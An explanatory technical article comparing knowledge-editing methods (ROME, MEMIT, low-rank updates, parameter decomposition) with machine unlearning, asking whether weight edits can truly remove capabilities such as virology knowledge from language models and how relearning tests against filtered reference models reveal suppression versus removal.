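# Can Selective Weight Editing Remove Whole Capabilities from a Language Model? Editing and Machine Unlearning Compared

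## What is a weight edit, and what would it mean to remove a capability?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by picking one token after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

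A weight edit is a deliberate change to chosen weights of a trained model. An engineer either computes the change from a formula or finds it with a short run of further training. Two research fields make such changes. Knowledge editing corrects specific facts, usually by replacing one answer with another. Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned from certain data, or no longer had certain knowledge. Methods from both fields can now change single answers. A capability is a larger target because it is something a model can do across many inputs, such as answering questions on virology or translating from Korean.

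### Why people want removal, and why they want it after training

Privacy was the first motive for machine unlearning. Models memorise personal details from web text, and data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to erasure. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, a decision that a court later set aside after OpenAI challenged it. Copyright is a second motive, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

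These two motives mostly concern particular records, but they can also apply to general skills. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions that a rival's model wrote. If the rival demands that the developer undo this, stopping the model from reciting those solutions does little good, because the model gained a general skill at mathematics from them.

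The third motive is to remove dangerous knowledge, and here the target is a capability from the start. Developers worry that models could help people make biological weapons. They worry most about open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A developer can delete the unwanted text from the training corpus and train the model again, but retraining a frontier model is often prohibitively expensive, as Yoon and colleagues note. Finding that text has become easier. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, object that labelling the sensitive parts of a corpus takes exhaustive human effort, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology text with automatic classifiers, using less than 1% of the computation that training took. A developer who decides before training what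 to leave out only has to add this filtering step, while one who receives a deletion request after release has to train a new model, and another for each later request. An edit starts from the finished model and changes only part of it.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020), and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels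 it.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. For example, if a passage begins with "Marie Curie" and continues with "she", a head can copy information from the name's position to the pronoun's. Each head computes how much each earlier position should count, combines the vectors at those positions accordingly, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

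The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It consists mainly of two weight matrices. A weight matrix is a table of numbers that maps an input vector to an output vector. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with the weights taken from the table. The first matrix maps the residual stream vector to a longer one, typically four times as long. A simple non-linear function then damps some of the resulting numbers and passes others on. Each number it outputs is the activation of one neuron. The second matrix maps these activations back to a vector of the original length.

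There is another way to write the same computation, and several editing methods depend on it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of an MLP layer for an input x as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … , where nᵤ = g(x · kᵤ)

Here g is the non-linear function. The vector kᵤ, a column of the first matrix, acts as a pattern detector, or key. The more closely the input matches it, the larger the activation nᵤ. The vector vᵤ, a row of the second matrix, is the value that the neuron contributes when there is a match. On this view, an MLP layer is a kind of memory that returns stored values when its input matches the corresponding keys.

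After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Every head and every MLP layer adds its output to that vector, so each token's score is, apart from some rescaling, a sum of their contributions. This makes selective editing plausible, because one can try to identify the components that contributed most to an answer and change those.

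Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Different pieces of information must therefore share space in the residual stream, and changing one may disturb others. Capabilities can also share weights. A target capability is entangled with the capabilities worth keeping when they depend on the same weights.

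### Low-rank updates

Suppose an engineer replaces a weight matrix W with W + Δ. The rank of Δ is the number of independent directions along which the change acts. The simplest case is rank one, which needs only two vectors, a and b. The change adds a multiple of b to the output, in proportion to how far the input points along a. An input at right angles to a gets exactly the same output as before, which is useful for altering one thing and leaving the rest alone.

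Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common way to train such a change. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze W and write the update as a product BA of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension r is the rank. Training changes only A and B, and B starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a task. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 dimensions, and a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-one update to it takes 24,576. After training, the engineer can add BA into W, so the model runs no slower than before.

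Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, meaning further training of all the weights. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what its thin matrices could hold. A low-rank update therefore has ample capacity to redirect a model's behaviour. It is much less clear whether it can remove what the model learned from trillions of tokens, since it changes the original matrix in only a few directions. Subtracting the update BA also recovers the original matrix W, which Hu and colleagues list as a convenience.

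### What an edit can aim at

The narrowest target of a weight edit is a single prediction, such as the probability of "Paris" after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". A fact is a broader target, because the edit has to hold across different wordings. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 as an example. An edit that changed the answer to one phrasing of the question but not another would have changed only a prediction.

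A subject contains many facts and the connections between them, and someone has to decide what it includes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. Yoon and colleagues ask whether the subject of explosives should include only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well.

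Skills are different again, because no list of facts adds up to a skill. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) set out to remove multiplication and division from small models while keeping addition and subtraction. An editor could delete every entry in the times tables and still leave a procedure that works on longer numbers. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "capability" for behaviour that does not rest on factual knowledge or memorisation alone, and note that unlearning such behaviour is less studied than unlearning facts. Much of the unlearning literature uses the word for subjects as well as skills, and this wider use is more practical when the concern is what a model could help somebody do.

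A behavioural tendency is what a model does by default, such as refusing requests for medical advice or swearing in casual conversation. Weight edits can change a tendency, but it is not a capability, so an edit can succeed completely and leave the related capability intact. A model that has stopped swearing can usually still write a swear word when a user asks for one in a line of dialogue, and a model that declines to discuss viruses may have kept all its knowledge of virology.

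### Removal, suppression and the filtered reference model

Suppression stops a model from showing a capability but leaves what the capability needs in the weights. Removal takes that out of the weights too, and the model then needs about as much training to regain the capability as to learn it for the first time.

Deeb and Roger define exactly what it means to remove a single fact from a model. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, which means that the final weights contain no information about which answer was true. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning would look no different. A model that merely declines to give the year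 fails this test, because the date can still be recovered from its weights. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess. The definition is also hard to extend to skills such as arithmetic, because it relies on imagining that a different answer was true, and we can't imagine a world in which 7 × 8 is 54.

Researchers therefore need another standard for capabilities, and they usually compare the edited model with a filtered reference model, which is trained from scratch without the target data. In the older, data-deletion version of this standard, which Yoon and colleagues defend, the developer has a training set D and a precisely specified subset F to delete. The reference is the model that the same training procedure produces from D without F. The specification is looser for capabilities. Lee and colleagues define their reference, which they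 call an oracle, as a model whose training data contained nothing directly related to the unwanted capability. The examples of what to remove (the forget set) and what to keep (the retain set) need not come from the original training data.

Such models exist. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Frontier models rarely have a filtered counterpart, so researchers usually have to argue from smaller models or less exact substitutes.

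A reference model may still answer some questions on the excluded subject correctly, because the same information appears elsewhere in permitted text or because general knowledge narrows the options. Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, could still produce basic French because it had learned from stray French phrases in English pages. The target score for an edited model is therefore the reference model's score, which may be well above zero.

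### What a claim of removal must show

Xu and colleagues require measurements showing that the target has little remaining influence, that the model still performs well enough on what should remain, and that little else has changed. They also ask whether the removal withstands recovery attempts and later updates. For capabilities, these conditions reduce to three: the model loses the target capability, it keeps its other capabilities (selectivity), and the loss lasts under a relearning test, in which the altered model is retrained on related data to measure how quickly the capability returns.

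The third condition is needed even when a model behaves just like the reference, as Lee and colleagues showed. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When both models were given 500 steps of training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model picked the language up much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the oracle in the same way, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. Since both models had been trained to imitate the oracle, the bilingual model's faster relearning must have come from what its old weights still held.

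We can conclude little from a single score, as a hypothetical example shows. Tests of dangerous knowledge often use multiple-choice questions with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. One such test is WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. Suppose a model scores 80% on a virology test of this kind, and three different edits each lower its score to 25%.

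| Invented model | Virology | Other biology | Virology after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 75% | 81% |
| Blunt edit | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| Hiding edit | 25% | 74% | 76% |
| Removing edit | 25% | 74% | 35% |
| Filtered reference | 29% | 75% | 36% |

On the virology test the three edits are identical, and each meets the first requirement, at least for questions in this format. The blunt edit has damaged the model so badly that it picks the first option whatever the subject; the second column exposes it. The hiding edit looks perfect until someone retrains the model on a modest amount of virology text, whereupon nearly everything comes back. (A score far below 25% would be no better. To avoid the right answer that reliably, a model needs some access to it.)

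The last column is meaningful only under two conditions. First, the retraining text must not contain the answers to the test, or the model could learn them from it. Deeb and Roger deal with this by retraining on some facts and testing on others that do not follow from them. Second, there must be a baseline. Deeb and Roger identify the lack of one as the main weakness of tests that measure only how fast a model relearns, because a given number of training steps does not show whether the information was hidden or absent. In the invented case, the baseline is the filtered reference model, which starts without virology and scores 36% after retraining on the same text. The model with the removing edit scores about the same, at 35%, while the model with the hiding edit scores far higher, at 76%.

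## How can an edit change a single prediction?

The best-known way to change one fact in a language model is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In one of the paper's illustrations, editing a single weight matrix changes the model's prediction of the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. ROME treats that matrix as a memory, relies on a guess about which layer holds the fact, and uses a formula to write a new entry while disturbing the others as little as possible.

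### The MLP layer as a memory

In the key-value view of an MLP layer, each neuron detects a pattern in the input and adds a stored value to the output. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this view on a trained 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

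The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared its top word with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, thousands of times the rate expected by chance, but almost never in the lower ten layers.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the exercise on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into more readable parts. However, one test measured how well a few features can predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment. On that test, a model with random weights scored 0.80, against 0.83 for the neurons of Gemma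 2 2B. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a neuron's readability is weak evidence that it stores knowledge.

A single neuron is also too small to hold a fact. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it.

Meng and colleagues instead define the key k as the list of all the neurons' activations at one position. The layer's second matrix W turns k into an output, Wk. If the columns of K are the keys that arose during training, and the columns of V are the desired outputs for those keys, then training has produced a W such that WK ≈ V. This interpretation of a matrix dates from 1972 and doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same edit to Mamba,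 a language model with a different architecture.

### Causal tracing

An editor still has to choose which of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers to change. Meng and colleagues chose theirs with a technique they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal vectors at every layer and position. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle". This obscures the subject of the prompt, so the model's prediction is usually wrong. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but restore the recorded vector at one layer and position, then let the model compute the rest. If this raises the probability of "Seattle", the restored vector must have carried information that the prediction depends on.

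They did this for 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. On average, the right answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a vector near the end of the computation raised this probability, as expected, since the model is about to give its answer there. Restoring a vector at the last token of the subject's name also raised it, by as much as 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at that position can't use the words that come after "Space Needle". Whatever it retrieves there must therefore cover several properties of the subject at once.

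The researchers then restored the MLP outputs and the attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring the attention outputs 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

These figures do not identify a single layer, because Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLP layers at a time after finding that restoring one did almost nothing. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, and picked one to edit. When they later tried edits at every layer and position of GPT-2 XL, edits at the last subject token generalised best, peaking at the 18th layer. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the default is layer 6. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*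 (2023) attributes this choice to averaged causal tracing results, but whether tracing finds the best place to edit is a separate question.

### Deriving the rank-one update

Let k be the key for the Space Needle, and let v* be an output that would make the model answer "Paris". The matrix W currently maps k to Wk, so the edit has to add the difference, v* − Wk, to the output when the input is k.

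A rank-one change can be written as ΔW = (v* − Wk)aᵀ, where aᵀ is the vector a laid out as a row. Given any input x, this change adds v* − Wk multiplied by the number aᵀx. The output for k will be exactly v* if that number is 1 when x = k. The simplest way to arrange this is to let a be k itself, divided by its squared length kᵀk:

ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

To check, apply the edited matrix to k:

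(W + ΔW)k = Wk + (v* − Wk)(kᵀk) / (kᵀk) = v*

This is the smallest change that sends k to v*, measured by the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. For any other input x, the output changes by (v* − Wk) × (kᵀx)/(kᵀk). When x has the same length as k, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, a standard measure of similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

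For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and suppose we want the key k = (1, 0) to produce v* = (0, 1). The matrix currently returns (1, 0), so its output must change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Since kᵀk = 1, the change ΔW has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives an edited matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Input | Similarity to k | Output before | Output after | Distance moved |
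|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 1.13 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The edit changes the output for k as intended and leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged, but it also changes the outputs for keys in between, and the closer a key is to k, the more its output changes. This spillover helps the edit hold across different sentences, where the key for the Space Needle varies slightly. But the key for another tower may also be similar, and then the edit changes the output for that tower too. Both effects come from the same fraction in this formula, so an editor using it cannot keep the first and avoid the second.

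This problem is more serious when the goal is to remove a capability, because a capability has many keys, and some of them will probably lie close to the keys of things worth keeping.

### What ROME's covariance term protects

The simple formula keeps ΔW small, but even a small change can do a lot of harm if many common inputs lie near k. ROME therefore minimises the error on the keys already in memory. It finds the new matrix Ŵ that minimises the total squared error between ŴK and V, subject to Ŵk = v*.

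The derivation takes a few lines. Meng and colleagues assume that the original W was already the best fit without the condition, which implies that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

To add the condition, they use a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising something under a constraint. This is a vector Λ, whose value they work out at the end. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, and writing C for KKᵀ leaves

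(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk = v* then fixes Λ, and the finished update is

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

This is the simple formula with k replaced by C⁻¹k in the row vector. The matrix C is the covariance matrix of the stored keys, without the average subtracted, so it describes how strongly the keys lie along each direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the row vector away from the directions where keys are concentrated, so the edit changes the output less for common keys. If the keys were spread equally across all directions, C would be a multiple of the identity and the two formulas would agree. No full list of the keys from training is available, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

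Suppose the sample in the two-dimensional example contains the key (0.8, 0.6) nine times, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. The new edit still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). It sends the common key (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.61, 0.79), a move of only 0.27, compared with 1.13 under the simple edit. But it sends the rare key (0, 1), which the simple edit did not move, to about (1.02, −0.02). Excluding the edited key, the total squared disturbance over the sample falls by about three-quarters, and most of what remains comes from the rare key.

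In two dimensions, the disturbance cannot fall anywhere else. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so the side effects can be less drastic, but the covariance term still protects what is common in the sample. It may give little protection to a subject or language that rarely appears in Wikipedia text.

### Choosing the key and the value

The formula needs a key k and a value v*. To find k, Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 short random openings, put the subject's name after each, and averaged the activations at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the key less dependent on any particular sentence.

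Gradient descent finds the output vector v* by adjusting it step by step in the direction that improves a score, while the model's weights stay fixed. The score rises with the probability of the new answer, "Paris". It falls if the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" changes, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The measure of that change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Once both vectors are known, the edit itself is a single calculation.

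The update is one column vector times one row vector. This structure may help others detect the edit, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify which layer an editor changed.

### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, for both the original wording and paraphrases. They also tested neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is still correct. For Curie, whose field was physics, these would be other physicists.

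The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements. Both kinds of fine-tuning update one layer, and the constrained kind also limits how much each weight can change.

| Method | False answer preferred | False answer preferred, reworded | True answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
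| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new answer, but the model then gave that answer for many of the neighbours too. Constrained fine-tuning left most neighbours unchanged but often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both reworded prompts and neighbours, lowering accuracy on the neighbours by less than three percentage points. The pattern was similar on GPT-J, which answered 83.0% of neighbours correctly before the edit, 78.9% after ROME, and only 10.3% after unconstrained fine-tuning.

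These percentages count a case as a success whenever the false answer is more probable than the true one, even if only slightly. After a ROME edit of GPT-2 XL, the false answer led by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the original wording, but by only 62.7 in paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers compared samples of generated text and judged ROME's output more consistent with the inserted fact than that of constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

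ROME's edits also work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits. This is because the key comes from the subject's name, so a prompt that doesn't mention the Space Needle won't produce that key. Meng and colleagues did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. ROME edits one fact at a time, but a successor, MEMIT, edits many at once.

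For removal, ROME's more important limitation is that it replaces an answer. It is designed to make the model assign a high probability to "Paris", and the rest of the network may still hold traces of "Seattle" after a successful edit.

### Splitting a model's weight matrices into rank-one pieces

ROME starts with a fact and computes a matrix change to fit it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, started with the matrices instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to split the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. They then changed one subcomponent by hand. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters.

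Each subcomponent is a matrix of the form uvᵀ. The vector v is its read direction, which determines the inputs it responds to, and u is its write direction, which determines what it adds to the output. The subcomponents of a weight matrix must add up to that matrix, apart from a small remainder. Countless splits meet this condition, and most would be meaningless. The goal is to find one in which each subcomponent has a specific function, so that the model needs only a few of them for any given token.

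The researchers find the subcomponents by training, starting with 38,912 of them spread over 24 weight matrices. A second neural network uses the model's activations to give each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A subcomponent rated 1 must stay fully switched on at that position, while one rated 0 should be removable, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. The researchers test these ratings by switching the supposedly unimportant subcomponents off to varying degrees and comparing the output with the original model's. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the ratings together to keep the output close to the original while rating as few subcomponents as possible as important. An additional penalty discourages subcomponents that are important too often.

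Bushnaq and colleagues require that the unimportant subcomponents can be switched off in any combination without changing the output. Switching them all off together isn't a sufficient test, because two subcomponents might push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Switching both off would change nothing, so they would look irrelevant, but switching off just one would alter the output. There are far too many combinations to try, so the team samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for others that change the output most. This adversarial search also matters in judging their circuit studies.

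By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were still in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many respond to recognisable things, such as the word "it" or opening brackets. The split is only approximate. When the researchers weighted each subcomponent by its importance and left out the remainder, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 9.4% of its training. A longer adversarial search also found harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320, compared with about 67 when all the weight matrices are set to zero.

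### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

To test whether the pieces were useful for editing, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face (a colon followed by the letter "o"). Because colons also appear in many other places, the edit had to act only where the model had detected the start of an emoticon.

They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction u with the direction that raises the score of "o". If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

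W′ = W − (u + αd)vᵀ

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's read value, vᵀx, is negative when it responds to an emoticon. The two negatives cancel, so the score of "o" goes up.

Like ROME's update, this edit is a rank-one change. ROME computes the row vector from the key of one subject, while this edit uses a direction the model already has for detecting a whole class of inputs. A single edit therefore covers colons, semicolons and equals signs when they begin an emoticon. That is broader than one fact but much narrower than a skill like translation.

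The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA fine-tuning of the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples. They measured side effects by the KL divergence between the edited and original models, both on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on general text.

| Compared with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | Smaller | Larger |
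| LoRA with 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

The hand edit beat fine-tuning only when training examples were scarce, and only on text away from the emoticons. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects as similarly low but acknowledges the gap. The comparison also favors LoRA slightly more than it appears to, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the training examples. Someone without the decomposition would have had to collect them another way.

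However, Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They also measured success only at positions where the chosen subcomponent was active, so an emoticon that only the other five detect would not have counted against the edit. The edit left those five unchanged. It shows that changing a single piece of the model can redirect a prediction, but it gives no reason to think the model has lost the ability to complete a smiley.

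### How much lies behind one prediction

The same decomposition can show how many subcomponents a prediction needs. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still produce this word with all the others switched off. They found a set of six, and with only those six active, the probability rose to 0.895.

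The six form two paths. One starts at "princess" and carries the information that the word refers to a female to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other starts at "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow the verb. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

The adversarial test shows that these six subcomponents are not the whole mechanism. When an optimiser switched the discarded subcomponents partly back on, in whatever combination hurt the prediction most, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her" when nothing else is running, but they cannot suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. The 0.895 probability already suggested a problem, since an accurate account of the model should not give a much higher probability than the model does.

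When the researchers required the set to withstand this kind of interference, they needed 150 subcomponents. Even then, the adversarial test lowered the probability to 0.443, so the set was still missing some of the relevant computation.

Removing one subcomponent, the one that delivers the female attribute in the last layer, is enough to make "his" the model's first choice instead of "her". Removing all 150 subcomponents behind the princess prediction would probably damage "his" as well as "her", because 95 of them also appear, at the same positions, among the 160 for "The prince lost his crown".

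In the other example, the model gives the closing angle bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". The two subcomponents that contribute most to this prediction are both in MLP layers. Removing one lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability goes to other delimiters, such as the round bracket ")", so the edited model still predicts a closing bracket, but often of the wrong type. A test that measured only the probability of ">" would miss this and count the edit as a success.

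The researchers also intervened earlier in the computation, removing the five subcomponents that write the output of the second layer's attention at the position of "v". The probability of ">" fell to 0.015, and the most likely next token became the end-of-document marker, at only 0.056. This seems closer to removing the prediction of a bracket altogether. However, these subcomponents also respond to commas in lists, HTML and mathematical notation, so removing them permanently would affect much more than angle brackets.

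## Can many small edits add up to removing a capability?

A field such as virology contains thousands of facts, too many to edit by applying ROME repeatedly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that on GPT-J, ROME works well for ten facts in a row, but its results are already declining at 32. The paper's own method, MEMIT, changes thousands of facts in one calculation.

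### Thousands of facts in one calculation

ROME requires the edited key to return exactly the new value. MEMIT accepts a small error on each new fact instead, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the major difference between the two objectives. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts, those of V₁ the desired outputs, and those of K₀ the keys already in memory. MEMIT finds the change Δ that minimises

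‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero and writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ, as before, gives

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix C again comes from a sample of text. Meng and colleagues multiply the sample average by a constant, typically 15,000, which sets how much weight the old keys get relative to the new ones.

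A single new key k of length 1 illustrates the compromise. Suppose that C multiplies k by a number c, which measures how heavily the old keys use that direction. The formula then produces a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the requested change, so the output moves 80% of the way to its target if c is 0.25 and 20% if c is 4. Facts are therefore harder to change when their keys lie in directions that the old keys use heavily.

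MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller changes to each matrix do less damage. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream vector at layer 8, at the last token of the subject's name. The edit to layer 3 then closes a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step, since changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

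The table shows GPT-J after 10,000 edits from CounterFact, the set of false statements that served to test ROME.

| Method | False answer preferred | False answer preferred, reworded | True answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

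ROME's scores were at chance level, so the model had lost both the old facts and the new ones. The fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text. MEMIT inserted nearly all the facts, but its score on the neighbours fell by about ten percentage points, compared with about four for a single ROME edit of the same model.

### What happens when edits accumulate

MEMIT made those 10,000 changes in one batch. A developer who receives requests over months has to edit a model that earlier edits have already altered, and this does much more damage to the model. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited LLaMA-2 7B one fact at a time and tested it on mathematical reasoning, summarisation, question answering and inference between sentences. With both ROME and MEMIT, its scores were fairly stable for the first 50 edits. By 100 edits, MEMIT had reduced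 them almost to zero. GPT-2 XL was largely unaffected after 300 MEMIT edits.

Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse to the condition number of the edited matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions. The condition number is the largest factor divided by the smallest, which are the matrix's largest and smallest singular values. They proved an upper bound on how far a stored key would have to shift after an edit to keep returning its old value. The bound rises with the condition number, so if earlier edits have raised that number, the 201st edit can do more harm than the first even if it is no larger.

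In their experiments, the smallest singular value barely changed while the largest kept growing. For the sum of all MEMIT updates to one matrix, the largest was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200. One reason is that edits overlap. In the extreme case of making the same edit N times, the updates add up in the same direction and the largest singular value grows N-fold.

A higher bound permits more damage but doesn't guarantee it, so the theorem alone does not show that the condition number causes the damage. Ma and colleagues also tested a remedy, PRUNE, which shrinks the largest singular values of the summed update. After 100 MEMIT edits with PRUNE, LLaMA-2 scored close to its original level. This supports their explanation, but PRUNE also makes the total change smaller. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) links the loss of general ability to the size of the total change, so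 the experiment can't separate the two explanations. PRUNE also helped little after many more edits. In a later comparison on Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits with PRUNE succeeded 68% of the time, against 66% for plain MEMIT.

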